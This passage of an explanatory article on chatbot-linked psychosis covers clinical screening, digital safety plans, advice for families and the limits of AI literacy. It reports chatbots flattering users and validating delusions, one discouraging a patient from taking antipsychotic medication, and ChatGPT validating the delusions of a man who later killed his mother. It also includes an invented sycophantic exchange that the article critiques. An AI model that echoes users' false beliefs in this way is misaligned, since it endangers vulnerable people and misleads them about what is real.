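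Clinicians may find it worth asking when a patient's chatbot use increases, even if the chatbot is harmless. If use rises before each episode, as showering did for Sarma's manic patient, it can serve as an early warning. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people among the changes that may come before a marked deterioration.

Hudon and colleagues say that why a patient uses AI is often more informative than how much, and they suggest that clinicians ask what needs it meets that other resources do not. Someone who summarizes lecture notes with ChatGPT needs little further questioning, but someone who spends hours a day seeking reassurance from it may need much more.

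Clinicians should ask about treatment as well as beliefs, including what the chatbot has told the patient about medication. Shah and Morrin describe a patient whose chatbot discouraged him from taking his antipsychotic. Hudon and colleagues would also ask whether AI has responded to the patient's beliefs differently from how other people have. This is a tactful way to find out about sycophancy, because the patient can answer without first conceding that the belief is false.

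Questions about drugs and psychiatric history come late in this order, but the answers may change treatment the most. A doctor can stop a stimulant the same day, as Ms. A's doctors did. In an emergency, it would make sense to ask these questions first.

The chat logs can fill gaps that an interview leaves. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that in some reported cases patients disclosed using a chatbot but not what they told it. Single replies in the logs may still look harmless. Sarma told UCSF Magazine about a colleague's patient who worries about her health and gives ChatGPT the same prompt about an ache 20 times a day. Each answer is suitably reassuring, but the repetition could worsen her anxiety.

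Pierre and his co-authors do not say that clinicians should routinely read chat logs. Doing so would take a lot of time, and the logs may contain private details about patients and their relatives and friends. A clinician could limit both problems by asking to see only the logs from the days around the onset of symptoms.

Clinicians also need to write down what they learn. Hudon and colleagues object that the note "uses ChatGPT" has little clinical value. Their sample note records hours of use, the purpose, whether the patient prefers AI to people, and any effect on beliefs, treatment decisions and daily life. If notes like that became common, studies of patient records would miss fewer cases.

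### The UCSF questionnaire

Sarma and his colleagues are developing a questionnaire to screen for problematic chatbot use. It borrows from psychiatrists' warning signs for gambling disorder and internet gaming disorder: whether people are honest with others about what they're doing, whether it affects their work or studies, and whether they have tried to stop and failed. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) similarly proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a behavioral addiction that can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis.

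The UCSF group has identified three further factors that may matter for chatbots:

- Functional dependence: the person can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot.
- Relational dependence: the person prefers the chatbot's company to that of family or friends, or feels that it understands them better than anyone else.
- AI literacy: how often the person believes AI over a human expert, and whether they think the chatbot has real feelings or consciousness.

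Sarma says that none of these is necessarily a problem alone, but a combination may be concerning. The second and third closely resemble immersion and deification, but the questionnaire is Sarma's project.

In fall 2026 Sarma described the tool as still in development and mentioned no validation. To validate it, the group would have to compare people's scores with independent clinical assessments, then choose a cutoff that identifies most of those with a problem without flagging everyone who relies on a chatbot at work.

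A questionnaire modeled on addiction may miss sudden cases. Ms. A had never used a chatbot before the sleepless stretch that put her in hospital, so she had not tried and failed to stop, and chatbot use had not harmed her schoolwork or friendships. The questionnaire might have worked better before her relapse, when she was relying on ChatGPT for emotional support.

Her case also bears on the third factor. *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility* stresses her expertise, and a test of technical knowledge would probably have raised no concern about her. The UCSF group is therefore wise to ask people what they believe about the chatbot instead.

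### Treatment and relapse

In their report on Ms. A, Pierre and colleagues set no chatbot-specific threshold for referral. Hudon and colleagues advise clinicians to follow normal practice, using established methods to assess the danger if AI has become involved in suicidal thoughts, self-harm, violence or a refusal of treatment.

A therapist or family doctor who sees someone with a new fixed belief, little sleep and growing agitation should arrange an urgent psychiatric assessment without first deciding whether a chatbot caused the symptoms. Ms. A was in a psychiatric ward within days of her first conversation with ChatGPT, which leaves little time to wait and see.

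Sheffield suggests that validating patients' experience may help them begin to rely on clinicians and family, instead of AI, to make sense of what is happening. A clinician can accept that a patient is frightened while disputing the delusion behind the fear. Sheffield also wants psychiatrists to regularly ask patients about their relationship with AI, because it may be isolating them.

Ms. A's medication, sleep and chatbot use had all changed by the time she relapsed, and clinicians can plan for such changes before a patient is discharged. The hospital and the outpatient psychiatrist could agree on how long the antipsychotic should continue and whether restarting the stimulant is worth the risk. The patient could plan for night shifts and flights, and decide what to use a chatbot for, if anything.

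Ms. A recovered twice while taking cariprazine, which suggests the drug helped, but doesn't prove she needed it, because her doctors also changed her other medication during the first admission. Pierre and colleagues say future research should examine whether drug treatment is necessary and whether their proposed preventive measures work. Some patients might recover with sleep and time away from the chatbot, without antipsychotics and their side effects. Until someone has studied this, withholding medication from a patient as agitated and disorganized as Ms. A would be risky.

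### The digital safety plan

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues propose a more elaborate way to prevent relapse. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinical teams routinely assess AI use and write "digital safety plans" with patients. Many psychiatric patients already have a relapse plan that lists their warning signs and what to do about them. The digital version would also include instructions for how the chatbot should respond.

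According to Sapatkin's *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (2025), the patient would write standing instructions for the chatbot, ideally with a clinician. These could include themes from past delusions, early signs of relapse in the patient's thinking, mood and behavior, and permission for the chatbot to step in gently if any of these return. The patient could add an "anchoring message" to their future self, which the chatbot would show when they are unsure what is real. Ms. A's instructions might mention her brother, hidden messages and nights without sleep.

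Pierre mostly advises people to use chatbots less and trust them less, whereas Morrin and colleagues expect patients to keep using them and want to make that safer. Their approach is more realistic for someone who needs a chatbot at work or won't give it up. Another advantage is that the chatbot is available in the middle of the night, when no clinician is.

The plan's weakness is that it depends on the product that may be causing the trouble. A patient's own instructions might weaken in long conversations, as ChatGPT's safeguards can. A patient who is becoming ill can also delete them or switch to another chatbot. Ms. A's prompts on her first night show how readily a user can push a chatbot to do the opposite of what such instructions ask. Morrin and colleagues propose the plan without reporting a trial of it. If the patient, the clinician and a trusted relative each kept a paper copy, the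 plan would at least still be available after a change of chatbot.

### The UCSF and Stanford chat-log study

Sarma, Pierre and other UCSF researchers planned a study with Stanford University to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. By fall 2026, Sarma was leading a study of this kind and inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry and behavioral health clinics to send in their logs. He had no results to report yet.

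The researchers want to know whether people write differently when they are ill. Someone with depression might choose different words, or write more or less than usual. The researchers are also looking for markers of mania and psychosis, and plan to examine how conversations that seem unusual or unsafe relate to the illness. Reliable markers could help clinicians notice a relapse earlier, and companies might use them to build guardrails.

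Researchers could also use time-stamped chat logs to see whether a patient's chatbot use rose before or after the first recorded symptoms, without relying on memory. They would still need separate information about the patient's sleep.

The study depends on volunteers who are already patients, so it cannot measure how often chatbot users in general become psychotic. It may also miss some of the most important cases, because a patient who distrusts the chatbot, as Ms. A did during her relapse, is unlikely to hand over a chat log.

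## What users and families should do

In an online thread in August 2025, Pierre advised users to stop using the chatbot, learn how it works, expect it to make errors, listen to people who have recovered, and seek psychiatric care if psychosis develops. Someone who is already psychotic should go straight to psychiatric care.

### Stopping and sleeping

Pierre and colleagues suggest restoring sleep and taking "digital detoxes", or periods away from the technology. They don't say how long a detox should last or how many hours of use are too many. Pierre told Yang and Young only that using a chatbot for hours on end is "probably not a good sign".

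In a video about Ms. A's case, Pierre stresses moderation, which is less strict than stopping. He hasn't said who should moderate their use and who should stop. A reasonable reading is that moderation is enough for most people, but that anyone who is losing sleep over a chatbot, or has come to believe things that alarm their friends, should stop altogether.

The simplest way to start a chatbot detox is to stop using the chatbot at night, which also protects sleep. People who stop should keep their old chats, because a clinician may find them useful. Someone who barely sleeps but still feels full of energy may be becoming manic, and needs a doctor more than a longer detox.

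### Why agreement is not evidence

Pierre wants users to understand that a chatbot's fluent agreement doesn't make a belief any more likely to be true. A language model predicts each word from the whole conversation so far, including the user's own messages. If a question contains an assumption, the model is more likely to give an answer that shares it, and the extra training that companies give their models can strengthen this tendency to agree. Each reply also becomes part of the conversation, so one encouraging answer makes another more likely.

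In an invented example, a man types, "My coworkers went quiet when I walked in, twice this week. How do I work out which of them is reporting on me?" The chatbot replies, "You're picking up on something real. Sudden silence often means people are holding something back. Start by noting who looks away first."

An AI-literate user would notice that the man asked which coworker was reporting on him, and that the chatbot never asked whether anyone was. Its only information about the office is what he typed, so it has no basis for calling his suspicion "real". If he follows its advice, he will also find more apparent evidence, because whenever two people make eye contact, one of them looks away first.

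He could open a new chat and ask why the silence might have nothing to do with him. He would probably get an equally fluent list of innocent reasons. If a chatbot argues well for whichever side the question favors, its answer is weak evidence about what is happening at the office, and he would learn more from a coworker he trusts. A newer model might well have challenged his assumption the first time, but he can't count on that.

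Sycophantic replies can sway people who aren't ill. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In the other, participants read a chatbot's reply to an imagined dilemma. Replies that affirmed the user's behavior made people less inclined to repair the relationship.

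Pierre's advice to expect errors is harder to teach now than in 2025, because chatbots have become much more accurate on questions with checkable answers. Someone who has watched a chatbot solve a hard mathematics problem may reasonably trust it with another. But that success doesn't make it reliable on whether a dead relative is sending messages, because there is nothing for it to check.

### People who have recovered, and when to see a psychiatrist

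Pierre recommends hearing from people who have recovered, and his work on conspiracy theories suggests why it might help. In *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs* (Pierre, 2026), an interview for psychiatrists, he says that believers often feel they have discovered a truth that everyone else is blind to, and that this feeling of being special is hard to give up. A user whose chatbot has announced a world-changing discovery may find the claim less convincing after meeting several strangers whose chatbots told them the same.

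Users have to choose the people they talk to carefully, though, because some groups can confirm a delusion. Pierre mentions support groups for people who believe in "gangstalking", the idea that governments or other groups are secretly harassing them.

In the same interview, Pierre explains how to judge when an odd belief calls for psychiatric care. He looks less at what people believe than at how convinced they are, how much of the day they spend on the belief, how emotionally invested they are and whether they act on it. Many people believe in aliens, for example, without thinking about them much. Delusions also tend to be about the believer, so "the government is hiding messages for me in my chats" is much more worrying than the common opinion that the government hides things.

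### Advice for families

Pierre has said the guidance he wrote in 2020 for relatives of QAnon believers applies to chatbot delusions too. QAnon is an American conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is fighting a secret cabal of Satanic pedophiles. Heavy (2020) summarized the guidance and interviewed him about it.

Pierre distinguished "fence-sitters", who are still looking for answers and may be open to facts, from "true believers", who usually aren't. Contrary evidence rarely works on a true believer because the believer and the person arguing with them don't agree on what counts as evidence. Ridicule might sway a fence-sitter but not a believer, and arguments tend to become fights about who is right.

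Pierre thought the best thing a relative could do was often to stay in touch, express concern and be available, which he called being a "North Star". The relative talks about other things where possible, and otherwise listens and makes clear that they are trying to understand. He also recommended borrowing from motivational interviewing, a method therapists use for addiction. The relative avoids disputing the belief and asks questions that lead the person to wonder whether the obsession is harming their life and whether it might be worth unplugging. With a chatbot user, "How have you been sleeping since you started talking to it at night?" is likely to go better than "It's lying to you."

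For relatives themselves, he suggested a Reddit forum where people describe what QAnon has done to their families.

Steve Eichel, a psychologist who specializes in cult recovery, gives much the same advice in Undark, which is to avoid confronting the person and to maintain the relationship whatever happens. Their agreement is reassuring, but their advice comes from professional experience, and neither man cites a trial. Pierre also told Heavy he had not worked with QAnon believers professionally.

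Ms. A's attempts to "unlock" her brother look somewhat like QAnon, which Pierre described as partly a role-playing game in which followers compulsively decode cryptic posts. But a chatbot user may have no fellow believers, in which case a relative who stays in touch is competing only with the chatbot.

Psychosis is much more urgent than belief in QAnon, which Pierre regards as a sign of social dysfunction more than of mental illness. A family can be patient with QAnon belief for months, but psychosis can put someone in hospital within days. Relatives should still avoid arguing, but they should arrange help at the same time.

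Many families will be facing psychosis for the first time, as the families of most Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis probably were. Young adults deserve particular attention because 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, according to RAND figures cited in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*. Most will come to no harm, but a parent can still ask, without accusing them, what the chatbot has been saying.

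### If the person refuses help

People with delusions often refuse treatment because they don't think they are ill. A relative may have more success offering help with something that does trouble the person, such as exhaustion or fear. For example, someone who believes they are on a secret mission might refuse to see a psychiatrist but agree to see a family doctor about trouble sleeping.

Relatives can also talk to the clinician. Privacy rules may limit what the clinician can tell them, but the clinician can still listen. The most helpful details are specific facts, such as how many nights the person has gone without sleep, what they have stopped eating, whether they have made threats, and which drugs they take. Pierre says in the 2026 interview that when he sees delusions in someone taking stimulants, he first tries to get them off the drug to see whether the delusions fade.

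The threshold for treating someone against their will is high. In the United States the rules vary by state, but a false belief is not enough on its own, however bizarre. Mental illness must usually have made the person a danger to themselves or others or, in most states, unable to meet basic needs such as food and shelter. In California, where Pierre works, someone who meets these criteria can be held for up to 72 hours for assessment and treatment. Families can ask for an evaluation, but they can't order a hold.

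This leaves a frustrating period in which someone is plainly unwell but doesn't meet the legal test. Staying in touch is most useful then, because a relative who still has the person's trust may be able to persuade them to go to hospital voluntarily and will notice if they get worse. Someone admitted voluntarily can still face compulsion later, as Østergaard's patient did.

If there are threats, weapons or talk of suicide, the family should call emergency services. In the United States they can also call or text 988, the suicide and crisis line. A man in Connecticut whose delusions ChatGPT validated killed his mother. Families can stay in contact with someone who has become dangerous without staying in the same house.

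### Does AI literacy protect people?

Pierre and colleagues support their call for AI literacy with Tully, Longoni and Appel's 2025 paper, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, which found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

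In these studies, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then rated, on a five-point scale, how willing they were to let a chatbot write their assignments. Students with ten fewer correct answers were about half a point more willing on average. Tully and colleagues found the same pattern across 27 countries and in several larger samples of adults. People who scored lower were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it, which statistically accounted for the link.

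These are correlations, though Tully and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. In a study of 401 people, for example, the link barely changed when they accounted for general knowledge, enthusiasm for technology and desire for independence. But they only measured literacy and didn't teach it, so the results can't show that teaching it would make AI seem less magical. They also measured willingness to use AI, which is very different from delusion.

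One of the study's findings fits Pierre's account of deification poorly. People with lower AI literacy saw AI as more magical, but they also saw it as less capable and feared it more. The study supports a link from ignorance to awe, but not to the excessive faith in AI's abilities that worries Pierre. The pattern also reversed for tasks that people don't associate with distinctly human qualities, where the more knowledgeable participants were keener on AI.

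Experiments that try to change people's responses are a better test, and their results are mixed. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to shift their political views. A brief warning that chatbots can do this, and may present facts selectively, cut the change in belief by about half. But the warning alerted people to a chatbot pushing someone else's view, whereas a sycophantic chatbot mostly pushes the user's own, which people have less reason to guard against.

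The results for sycophancy are weaker:

- Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Users' mistakes found their way into the assistant's advice and made the final rankings worse. Training in how to write prompts reduced the direct copying of mistakes but did not stop them from spreading.
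- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of warning label with no label. As the title indicates, people saw the chatbot differently but were still influenced by its advice.

Even when an intervention works, knowledge may not be what protects people. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. Afterward they rated their own AI literacy higher and were harder for AI to persuade, but the rise in literacy did not explain the resistance. A test of knowledge, rather than self-ratings, might have found a link, or the exercise may simply have made participants warier.

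Pierre said in an interview that some research finds intelligent or educated people especially prone to motivated reasoning, because their critical thinking skills make them good at dismissing findings they dislike. Someone who knows how language models work could use that knowledge to explain why their own conversation is an exception.

None of these experiments included people with psychosis or people who had gone two nights without sleep. A short, specific warning seems worth giving to users who are well. It is less likely to help once a delusion has formed, because the person may incorporate the warning into it. Teaching could become useful again during recovery. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026), a review, proposes adding lessons about sycophancy to treatment, along with family intervention and social support.

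### Who is responsible?

In his 2026 letter to the journal that published Ms. A's case, Amandeep Jutla objects to relying on AI literacy, partly because people tend to treat a chatbot as human even when they know better, as Ms. A did. He also thinks companies encourage users to deify chatbots. They sell text predictors as "AI", a name that calls to mind the likable machines of science fiction, and give them mystical-looking logos. Their chief executives promise PhD-level expertise in everything. A user who treats the chatbot as an oracle keeps paying for it. In Jutla's view, deification is therefore the predictable result of design and marketing, "not a misunderstanding", and education alone can't overcome it.

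Pierre worries that psychiatrists who emphasize AI literacy will help chatbot companies by drawing attention to individual users and away from the companies' practices. He compares this to gambling, where the industry steered research and policy toward individuals with a gambling problem and away from its own practices.

In advice to marketers, Tully and colleagues inadvertently strengthen Pierre's case for AI literacy. They suggest that companies may benefit from targeting consumers who know less about AI and emphasizing its apparent magic, and warn that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal. If they are right, companies have a commercial reason not to teach the literacy Pierre recommends.

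In a reply in the same journal, Pierre agreed that prevention needs safer products as well as better-informed users. The safety measures he listed were less sycophancy, detection of mental health problems, stronger warnings and more therapeutic responses. He preferred to compare chatbots to tobacco and guns, where he thinks makers and consumers should share responsibility for preventing harm. But he noted that those industries resisted safety measures that cut into profits, and often adopted them only under pressure from regulation and class action lawsuits. He was "not particularly sanguine" that chatbot companies would do better, given the backlash against GPT-5.

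Pierre did not answer the point about Ms. A's expertise. Her case shows that understanding the technology isn't sufficient protection, though one patient can't show that such understanding never helps.

Josh Au Yeung, a neurology registrar at King's College London and clinical lead at the AI company Nuraxi.ai, places more of the responsibility on developers. He told Clegg (2025), in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, that consumers and patients are not responsible for preventing these harms, and that the onus is on "us", the developers, to build in safeguards.

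Pierre and his colleagues tested several companies' models on the same 16 simulated conversations in which a delusion develops. All the models sometimes failed to challenge the delusion, but their performance varied widely. Anthropic's Claude 4 did best on all three measures and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. The simulated user was the same each time, so the differences came from the products. Au Yeung added that larger models are not necessarily less sycophantic, so companies can't expect the problem to disappear as their models grow.

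Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, told Clegg that developers know the most about their products and have the most control over them. She wants the law to hold developers liable for harm, as it does the makers of other consumer products.

Pierre's idea of shared responsibility is easiest to defend for users who are well and can decide how long to spend with a chatbot and how far to trust it. It is much harder to defend for someone like Ms. A on her second night without sleep. She could no longer exercise that judgment, so the company, the only other party to the conversation, had to have exercised it when it built the chatbot.
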